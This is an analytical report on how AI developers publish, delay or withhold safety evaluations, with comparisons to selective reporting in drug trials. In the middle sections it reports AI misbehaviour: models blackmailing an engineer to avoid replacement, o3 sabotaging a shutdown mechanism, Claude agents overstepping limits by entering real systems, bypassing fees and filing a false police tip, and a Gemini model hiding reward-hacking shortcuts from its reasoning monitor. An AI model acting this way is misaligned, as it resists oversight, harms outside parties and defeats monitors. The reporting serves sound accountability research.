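Some revision is unavoidable. Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, when its models could do little except chat, and keeping bad tests for the sake of consistency would make nobody safer. A change deserves more suspicion when the company already has a result near the old pass mark, when the new rule spares it a burden, and when the rule applies immediately to the model it is about to release. The change is more suspicious still if the stated reason was equally true a year earlier. Internal emails showing that managers knew the result and asked for a different rule would be much stronger evidence than any of these signs.

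By these standards, the clarification of April 2026 seems harmless, and the narrower security rule of May 2025 comes closest to opportunism. Anthropic made a much larger change when it ended its promise to hold back, but it openly presented this as a major change, so the objection is more to the new rule than to any concealment. The July definition is the hardest to judge because its logic is sound but its timing was convenient.

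A developer could remove much of the doubt by judging the next model under both the old rule and the new one and publishing both results. It could also announce a looser rule several months before using it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company only has to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can announce a new pass mark and apply it to a model on the same day.

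## Publishing, delaying and leaving out evaluation results

A developer can publish its safety results when it releases a model, publish them weeks later, publish only some of them, or withhold them all. Outsiders can at least check when results were published. In 2025, several large developers released models weeks before publishing the system cards, or without publishing one. By the autumn of 2026, the leading American companies generally published some documentation at launch, and critics complained more about omissions than delays. In the same period, companies published some unflattering results that they could have withheld.

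### Late and missing system cards

| Model | Release | Safety report | What was late or missing | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | System card, for about three weeks | It would publish the card when it opened the tool to more subscribers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short card in mid-April, full report on 17 June | System card, for about three weeks | The release was experimental and a report was coming |
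| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | System card | It was not a "frontier" model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | System card, for six weeks | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | With the release | Apollo Research's formal assessment | Apollo's experiments would have taken too long |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 2026, after a June preview | A system card for each version | Risk tiers described in a May policy | Another framework remains the main one |
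| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September 2026 | System card | The same risk tiers | The same |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October 2026, announced on 30 September | 13 October 2026 | Safety report, for 13 days after the announcement | The model was "rolling out soon" |

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, it advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a system card two weeks later. A spokesperson had told them on 2 April that Google tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". Google also told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. Experimental status might justify an unfinished card, but the public could already use the model, and by its own account Google already had test results. Readers in launch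 week could compare the model's coding scores with those of its rivals but could not look up how dangerous it was.

In July 2023, Google had signed White House commitments that included publishing safety reports for major models more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar promises to the G7 in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the model card Google published in April was short and that an AI governance expert called it "meager". The full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (Google, 2025), came out 12 weeks after the model's release. Google also didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government's testers had examined the model.

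OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, was first available only to subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI did not publish its system card for the tool until it offered access through cheaper subscriptions. A company can reasonably treat a small launch as a trial, but someone planning an attack could easily pay $200 for access.

OpenAI had a stronger case for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. The White House commitments covered only models that advanced the state of the art, and two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI released the more capable o3 with a full card. But GPT-4.1 was much better at coding than the model many customers were replacing with it, and OpenAI published those coding scores in its launch post. If the company decides which models count as "frontier", it can also control which safety results the public sees.

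xAI advertised record scores for Grok 4 and published no safety results with them. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this openly, which is unusual between rivals. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities. His statement shows that results existed about a month before xAI published any.

These cases show no clear financial pattern. xAI and OpenAI needed outside money and Google didn't, yet Google's card was about as late as OpenAI's. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first and best. That pressure could come from customers, investors or the managers' own ambition.

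### What the 2026 reports left out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the first week of September 2026. Most models now come with some mix of benchmark results, safety evaluations and technical reports, but *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found these hard to compare. Companies often test different things, and even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

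In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which a new Californian law required. In it, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or Astra.

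OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had tested both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had published Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, in which AI systems escape human oversight.

OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test environment, so it wasn't hiding the subject. But each risk tier commits the company to particular safeguards, whereas an incident report describes something that has already happened. A manager might therefore be more willing to publish an embarrassing incident report than a risk tier. Nobody has shown that this was OpenAI's reason. It may simply have had two overlapping policies and followed the one its staff knew.

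Google reported its evaluations of Gemini 4 Argon better than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and Google made it generally available on 13 October. That day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to safety. The accompanying report is more than 90 pages long and has sections on outside testing, elicitation and whether the model underperforms on purpose. Google still promoted the model for two weeks before readers could see either document.

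Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results than American developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the researchers could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and only nine of those results were available by launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately. A fair comparison would need the same count for American developers, including minor releases and older models.

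A company can also leave out a result and admit it. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes a passage from the October 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 about tests that put the model in extreme situations, such as having a chance to frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model had often remarked that it was being tested and might behave differently in a real situation. Readers can't check the scores, but they can think less of the model if they find this reason weak. By admitting that it ran the tests, Anthropic gave up the protection that silent companies have in Dye's model, where outsiders can't tell whether a company has a result to disclose.

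### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a database to find out how much information usually comes with a published score. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. The researchers collected scores from leaderboards, standard testing software and volunteers. They matched the different names that sources use for the same model, then checked what a reader could learn about each score.

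They first asked whether a score came with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. They set a low standard, requiring only the temperature and the model's maximum output length for an ordinary test. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, they also required the scaffolding, the plan for the test and the limits on each attempt. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. The plan and the limits were missing for every agent test.

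A model that can write twice as much before it answers may solve more problems, so readers who don't know the output limit can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a higher limit.

Developers seemed to document their scores worse than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both had tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic details on average and developers gave 0.0%. The developers' figure looks too low, because some do publish these details. DeepSeek's R1 report, for example, gives the temperature and the maximum length. Details in a company's PDF may not have reached the database, so the true gap could be smaller.

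The second finding was that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so hardly any scores had been checked by a second party. Independent checking was rarest on agent benchmarks, where buyers might want it most. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on those benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure is only partly reassuring, because although anyone can run a public safety benchmark on a public model, outsiders usually can't repeat the safety tests in a system card.

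When different organisations did report the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Among all pairings with more than one party, the share was only 7.2%. The researchers count these two sets differently, so the higher figure applies only to a small part of the database.

Even 51.9% is not evidence that developers inflate half their scores. The two testers may have used different settings, and the researchers didn't allow for chance. On a 30-question test, two extra correct answers raise a score by almost 7 percentage points. The published findings also don't show whether the developer's score was usually higher.

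The third finding is that the database has no links to preregistrations for any of its 635 benchmarks. A preregistration is a dated record of a test's design, made before anyone knows the result. The database's field for these links is new, so somebody may have preregistered a test without the researchers finding out, but a few links would probably have turned up if the practice were common. Other documentation was also sparse. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for, or about three of 28 items.

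The audit can't measure selective disclosure, because unpublished tests don't appear in the database. If a developer ran 50 tests, withheld the 40 worst results and documented the other ten perfectly, it would appear very open. Company safety rankings and reporting standards such as STREAM have the same weakness where they rely on published reports. To count the missing results, a researcher would need a list of the tests each company started.

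### Bad results that companies published

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card that described a test in which the model tried blackmail. The testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails indicating that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also prompted it to think about the long-term consequences of its situation. Even when the emails suggested that its replacement shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

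Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not estimate how often Claude blackmails people in practice. Many headlines omitted this context. According to Goldman, people on social media attacked Anthropic over the test results, and some commentators thought the results would make users distrust both the model and the company.

A month later, Anthropic ran a similar test on models from several developers and found that most, like Claude, would resort to blackmail. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released without a system card, did so in 80% of runs. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its competitors were no better. Still, the public had spent a month associating blackmail with Claude mainly because Anthropic had tested for it and published the results.

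Google's unfavourable result, from October 2026, concerned the reasoning that a model writes out while working on an answer. Developers read this reasoning to catch "reward hacking", where a model uses a shortcut to earn a high training score without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google had accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts that appeared in its reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning them.

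*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 would have been silent. By the end it would have taken about 126, with about 46 silent, roughly a fourfold increase in silent shortcuts.

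In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's shortcuts appeared in the reasoning about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The finding is useful to every developer, since many rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and the same mistake could make a dangerous model look honest. However, Google had little to lose by publishing it, because the training run was small, wasn't part of any product, and was described in a short passage deep in a long report.

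On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude, during hacking tests, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and a mistake in the set-up connected the model to the internet although its instructions said it had no access. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases, but the search missed some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case, from January. By then Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

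A month later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee required to access data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

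One of the affected organisations, the Philadelphia police, spoke publicly. On 18 July Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on the force's site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

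The police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, but the gap was 81 days. How bad this looks depends on when Anthropic found the tip. The delay points to a monitoring problem if Anthropic took 11 weeks to notice the tip in its own logs, but to a lack of candour if it noticed after a week and waited another ten to report it. The missed January case suggests that slow detection is at least plausible.

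### What openness cost, and what rivals could learn

The October disclosure got a hostile reception. The headlines *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) and *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) hardly match Anthropic's description of "minimal" impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic also briefed the White House and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Losing web access makes some tests less realistic.

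Investors didn't visibly punish Anthropic for its disclosures. They valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, two months before the blackmail story, and at $183 billion in September, when it raised another $13 billion. It filed publicly for its IPO 17 days after the disclosure about real websites, and then sold its shares above the original price range. But revenue was growing so fast in both years that it could have hidden a moderate loss of trust, so we can conclude only that the disclosures didn't prevent Anthropic from raising money on excellent terms.

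The 2026 disclosures came in the months before a listing, which doesn't fit a simple theory that capital market pressure keeps companies silent during that period. But fear of shareholder lawsuits could also have encouraged Anthropic to disclose the results before it listed.

A rival deciding whether to copy Anthropic would want to know how likely someone else is to reveal the problem. Suppose publishing a bad result costs $100 million in lost sales, and being caught hiding it costs $500 million. A company that cares only about money would stay silent if the chance of being caught were below 20%. That chance is high when a model has tampered with someone else's website, because the victim has records. Anthropic could hardly have kept the story quiet after telling the police.

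Outsiders are much less likely to discover an omitted result if it comes from an internal test. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the blackmail results before the release, although outsiders can sometimes find similar behaviour later. Goldman cites Palisade Research, which reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. No outsider could have discovered Google's training run. The blackmail report is the best evidence of candour among these cases, because Anthropic could have left the result out and it concerned the product the company was launching that day.

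Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other companies to disclose less. The public record since then doesn't show this. OpenAI had launched a web page of safety results in the same month as the blackmail report, and in September 2026 it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour, according to Fortune. Google's Argon report was far longer than its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a company that decided to disclose less would leave no public record of that decision, so the visible cases probably make the industry look more open than it is.

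Companies sometimes get praise for openness too. In November 2026 OpenAI released software that detects images of child sexual abuse, with a model card detailing how well it performed. Platforms had previously relied on a few such tools whose makers disclosed very little. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card gave users the information they needed to use the tool well and improve it, and that other makers had been reluctant to go first. OpenAI risked less than Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI's revenue doesn't depend on this tool.

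## Whether dependence on investors causes the bias

If dependence on investors makes companies report their evaluations less honestly, reporting should be worse at companies that rely heavily on outside money than at companies that don't. It should also be worse when a company is about to raise money or list its shares than at other times. Other causes could produce either pattern, so finding them would be only weak evidence that investors are responsible. But if careful studies found neither, it would be hard to believe that investors have a large effect.

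### Comparing companies by who funds them

The broadest comparison of the companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+) on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows each company's main source of money at that date, its overall score, and its grades in the two areas closest to the reporting of evaluations.

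| Company | Main source of money | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private investors | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | Private investors | 2.28 | C+ | B- | C+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 2.01 | C+ | B- | C to C |
| Meta | Its own advertising business | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D to D+ |
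| Z.ai | Shareholders, after a Hong Kong listing in January 2026 | 0.88 | F | D | D to D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, listed in New York and Hong Kong | 0.87 | F | D | D- to D- |
| xAI | SpaceX, which was about to list | 0.65 | D- | D | D to F |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | 0.47 | F | D- | D to F |
| Mistral | Private investors | 0.33 | F | D- | Not graded before |

The first prediction fits these results poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had raised enormous sums from outside investors, came first and second, while DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, failed. Mistral, which also depends on investors, came last.

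The four companies that depended directly on outside shareholders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Mistral) averaged 1.54, and the other five averaged 1.06. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but nine companies are too few to show much. Of the 126 ways to pick four of the nine companies, 28 (22%) give the chosen four at least as large a lead. The result also depends on how xAI is classified. It belonged to a larger company, but that company was days away from listing. Counting xAI in the first group cuts the gap from 0.47 to 0.19.

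The companies also differ in many ways besides funding. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition listed the tests each company had reported in four areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and scheming or misaligned behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported tests in all four areas, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had reported none for the models the edition examined. Funding sources varied within both groups. Among the Chinese companies at the time, a hedge fund owner paid for DeepSeek, venture investors funded Z.ai, and Alibaba's AI team was part of a listed company. In these six cases, country predicts reporting much better than funding does, perhaps because American companies are used to documenting their safety work in public and Chinese companies answer more to their regulators.

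Investment also pays for testing, so a company that has just raised a very large sum can afford more evaluators than a small one. The companies with the most capable models have the most dangers to test for. Anthropic's reporting could therefore be better than DeepSeek's and still be worse than it would have been without investors.

The index is also a poor measure of bias. It grades safety practice in general, including military work and protection for whistleblowers. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and answering counted towards the grade. The institute relies mostly on what companies publish and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company that hid its worst results could score well.

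Critics also question the index's judges and criteria. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several of the judges share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, which outsiders can examine. That is a reasonable objection to using the index to measure openness, although Mistral could still publish its own safety tests.

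### Changes as companies prepared to list

The grades also allow a crude test of the second prediction. Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade listed their shares or prepared to list them between December 2025 and June 2026. Three of these (OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai) got a lower grade in July, and the fourth, Anthropic, kept the same grade. Among the other four companies, only DeepSeek's grade fell.

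This fits the theory, but chance alone would put at least three of the four falls in the first group about 24% of the time. The index also had two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and it lost marks over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children. DeepSeek was also under some investor influence, since its founder was already seeking investors in May.

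The late system cards of 2025 don't settle the timing question either, since Google's was late too.

### A search for gamed benchmarks

A company that wants to impress investors with capability scores could train its models for the benchmarks it advertises, or advertise only the benchmarks where they do well. Either way, its models should look more capable on the benchmarks that companies report than on those they ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested for this difference and found no statistically significant sign of it.

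They first needed a way to compare scores from different tests, since 60% on an easy test may show less ability than 20% on a hard one. Their statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, on the same scale:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. With a slope of 1, an AI model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty would score 73%. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units of capability a year.

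To look for gaming, they counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones. They then estimated every AI model's capability twice, once from each group.

To make the two estimates comparable, the researchers put one benchmark in both groups and fixed its difficulty and slope. They repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks. On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

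To see whether luck could explain the gap, the researchers shuffled the benchmarks into two random groups, 100 times for each reference benchmark. The random groups produced a gap at least as large as the observed one in 10% to 37% of shuffles, depending on the reference, and in 22% on average. Researchers usually call a result significant only when this figure is below 5%.

The paper doesn't calculate the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, but a rough estimate is possible. If the random gaps follow a bell curve and 22% of them are at least 0.12 units in either direction, their standard deviation is about 0.1 units. The true gap would then have to be about 0.27 units, or half a year of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If the 22% counts gaps in only one direction, the true gap would have to be larger.

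The ten most capable models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, so gaming could have changed their order without the test detecting it. The result is evidence against very large distortions, but it is compatible with distortions of the few points that decide which company tops a launch table.

Other choices also made gaming harder to find. Ho and colleagues deliberately favoured models that nobody had heavily tuned for one benchmark. This suits a study of general progress, but it excludes some of the models most likely to show gaming. Epoch AI, where three of the five authors worked, had run some of the tests itself, and those scores can't show whether a developer published only its luckiest run. The other two authors worked at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study and might prefer a finding that developers don't game their tests. The code is public, though, so anyone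 can check the analysis.

The test also provides little evidence about the influence of investors, because it averages over all the models. Researchers could use the same method to compare the gap for OpenAI's models with the gap for Google's, although splitting the data would further reduce the statistical power. The test also covers capability benchmarks, so it can't show whether companies withhold bad safety results.

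### Other reasons for the same behaviour

Competition for customers explains much of the evidence at least as well as pressure from investors. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came near a danger threshold, in some cases because rivals might not pause too. Google and Meta pay for AI largely from advertising, yet they retreated from their promises along with the two companies that needed private investors. Google's and Meta's shareholders may also want them to stay ahead of rivals, but managers afraid of losing customers to OpenAI would want that even without shareholders.

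Customers can also affect scores without dishonesty. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench and worse on a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. They took this as weak evidence that the two companies concentrate on different skills. Anthropic sells a lot of software tools, so it would want its models to be good at coding even if investors ignored benchmarks.

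A team that runs out of time should leave out reassuring results as well as alarming ones, whereas a team that wants to look good should mostly leave out the alarming ones. A researcher would need to see the unpublished results to tell the two apart. Even then, the rush may be due to investors, if managers have promised them a launch date. In that case, a study that compared only equally rushed launches would remove part of the effect it was trying to measure.

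The risk of helping an attacker can justify leaving out some details of a test, but it doesn't explain why reports omit who paid the testers or how much text the model could write.

Lawyers may also advise a company to say less, especially before a listing, when American securities law restricts how it can promote its shares. This caution depends on the capital markets, but unlike a wish to look good, it discourages favorable claims as well as admissions of problems. Such caution evidently didn't stop Anthropic from disclosing several embarrassing incidents in the months before its listing.

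Sometimes a missing score means only that a test has become too easy. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found no reported scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics, for four leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The Indian company Sarvam AI reported 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. The leading developers' models would presumably do very well on both, so the developers are probably not hiding bad results. Agarwal and Jain caution that a missing score could mean a company didn't run the test, ran it and kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or thought it didn't apply.

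Evaluators may also believe in their product. Someone who has spent a year making a model safe may blame an alarming result on the test and rerun it, but accept a reassuring result at once. That would bias the results even at a company with no investors. Since many staff own shares, sincere optimism is very hard to separate from financial interest, and the staff themselves may not know which is affecting them.

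*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, collected accounts from inside the companies that support several of these explanations. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it published most of its work on existential risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers described weighing the value of publishing against the effort or the commercial cost.

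Google DeepMind had some of the firmest restrictions. The post cites a Financial Times report that the company could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that former researchers found it wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, so this again points towards competition. But these accounts mostly concern research papers, and a company might treat the safety tests of a new model differently. According to the post, lack of time, the effort of publishing and other harmless reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work.

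### Research that could isolate the effect of investors

Researchers could score a company's system cards before and after each financing date and compare the change with the change at a company that wasn't raising money. Suppose the first company's average on the two-point scale used by Staufer and colleagues falls from 1.2 to 0.9 before a funding round, while the other company's falls from 1.2 to 1.1. The second company's fall of 0.1 represents the industry trend, so the funding round accounts for at most the remaining 0.2 of the first company's fall.

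The comparison works only if the second company is unaffected, and few were in June 2026. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed a week after Anthropic and in the same week that SpaceX listed. The following months allow a better comparison, because Anthropic listed in November while OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027.

Financing events are also too frequent for a loose definition of "before" to be useful. Anthropic raised money in February and May 2026 and listed in November. If a researcher counts the 60 days before each event, those periods cover about half of the year, so about half of all model releases would fall in them by chance.

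A study would also need many reports. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, it would need about 63 reports near financing dates and 63 others for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.2. It would need more in practice, because reports from the same company resemble each other.

DeepSeek is an unusually clear case of a change in funding. It closed its first outside round in June 2026, just after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and its founder led the round, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). By November the investors in its second round held 17.3% of the company, which that round valued at about $92 billion, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported. But DeepSeek's earlier reports contained so little that they could hardly get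 worse, so the company is a better test of the opposite theory, that investors demand more openness.

Companies choose when to raise money, and they may choose moments when their models are doing well. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying events that change a company's need for money but are unrelated to its models. If a rise in interest rates made capital scarce, companies that were short of cash would feel more pressure than those with plenty. If only the cash-short companies' safety reports then became thinner, investor pressure would be a likely cause, although these companies may also cut their testing budgets to save money.

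Drug researchers have compared trials of the same drug under different sponsors, so that differences between products don't affect the comparison. For AI, a developer and an outside tester could run the same test on the same model. Researchers could then check whether the developer's score is more flattering when a funding round is near.

A relatively inexpensive experiment could test whether dependence on investors causes the bias. Researchers could give a few hundred professional evaluators the same ambiguous safety result and ask whether they would publish it, rerun the test or call it a failure. Half of them, chosen at random, would also read that the company is raising money next month. Any difference between the two groups' answers beyond chance would be due to that sentence. The study might underestimate the effect, because evaluators may behave better in an experiment than when their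 own shares are at stake.

Internal records would be the most direct evidence. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies have multiplied, and each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. Logs would show which tests a company started and when managers saw the results. Drafts of a system card would show what managers removed, and emails might show whether they did so because they were worried about investors, customers or attackers.

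These records would be unrepresentative, because people sue after something has gone wrong and lawyers quote the most damaging emails. The current suits mostly concern chatbots and suicide, so the records may not cover tests of AI hacking or weapons capabilities. A researcher who found an email asking colleagues to delay a result until after a funding round would still need to know how often managers delayed results when no round was near.

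## Selective reporting and outcome switching in drug trials

Outsiders have no list of the tests that an AI developer starts, but researchers have had such lists for drug trials for decades. Companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial they intend to use in support of a new drug, and ethics committees keep each trial's protocol, the plan its investigators write before they enrol patients. Researchers have compared these files with medical journals to measure how many results went unpublished and how many changed before publication.

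### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. Before each trial, the company had told the FDA which measure would be the primary outcome and how it would analyse the data. Afterwards it had to submit the results of that analysis, along with the raw data. The researchers then looked for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the company whether one existed.

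| FDA's judgement | Trials | Positive in the journal | Not positive in the journal | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have seen 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successes among the 74 trials, or 51%.

Eleven of the articles presented a trial as positive when the FDA had not. In each of these trials, the primary outcome had shown no significant benefit, and the article highlighted a more favourable result. Nine of the 11 left out the original primary outcome. Few articles overall identified their primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues assumed it was the first comparison in the results. That assumption involves some judgement, but a busy doctor would probably read the articles the same way.

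The researchers also measured how much better the drugs looked in the journals. They used the effect size, which is

g = (average result on the drug − average result on the placebo) / standard deviation

The FDA's data gave an average effect size of 0.31 across all the trials, while the journal articles gave 0.41, which is 32% higher. The inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. If patients' results had a standard deviation of 8 points on a depression scale, the drugs would beat the placebo by about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and about 3.3 points in the journal articles.

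In the FDA's data, the trials that reached a journal had an average effect size of 0.37, and the 23 that didn't had an average of 0.15. Leaving out those 23 trials raised the overall average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials raised it to 0.41. Roughly 60% of the inflation therefore came from missing trials and 40% from altered reporting. A reader who checked only the published articles against the FDA's files would have found the altered reporting but not the effect of the missing trials.

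*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74. The FDA judged 52 of the 105 trials negative or questionable. Of those 52, 27 were never published in a journal, ten were published as positive, and five more were described in their abstracts as showing that the drug worked, although the results didn't support it. At most ten of the 52 were therefore plainly reported in a journal as failures.

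Companies can also hide a failed trial by combining it with another. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, describe two failed trials of desvenlafaxine. The only article about them pooled their patients and used a different method for handling dropouts, which produced a statistically significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results using the original method, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large if the drug did nothing) was 0.27, far above the usual limit of 0.05. The article did not report the separate failures until the fifth page of its results.

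Turner, Matthews and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them. Their findings also don't isolate the effect of money, because nearly all such trials come from companies that want approval for a drug, and they had no trials without a commercial sponsor for comparison.

### Protocols compared with papers

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, studied a broader mix of trials. They searched the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark and found 274 randomised trials from 1994 and 1995, of which 102 had led to at least one journal article. Companies had fully funded 56 of the 102 and partly funded another 17.

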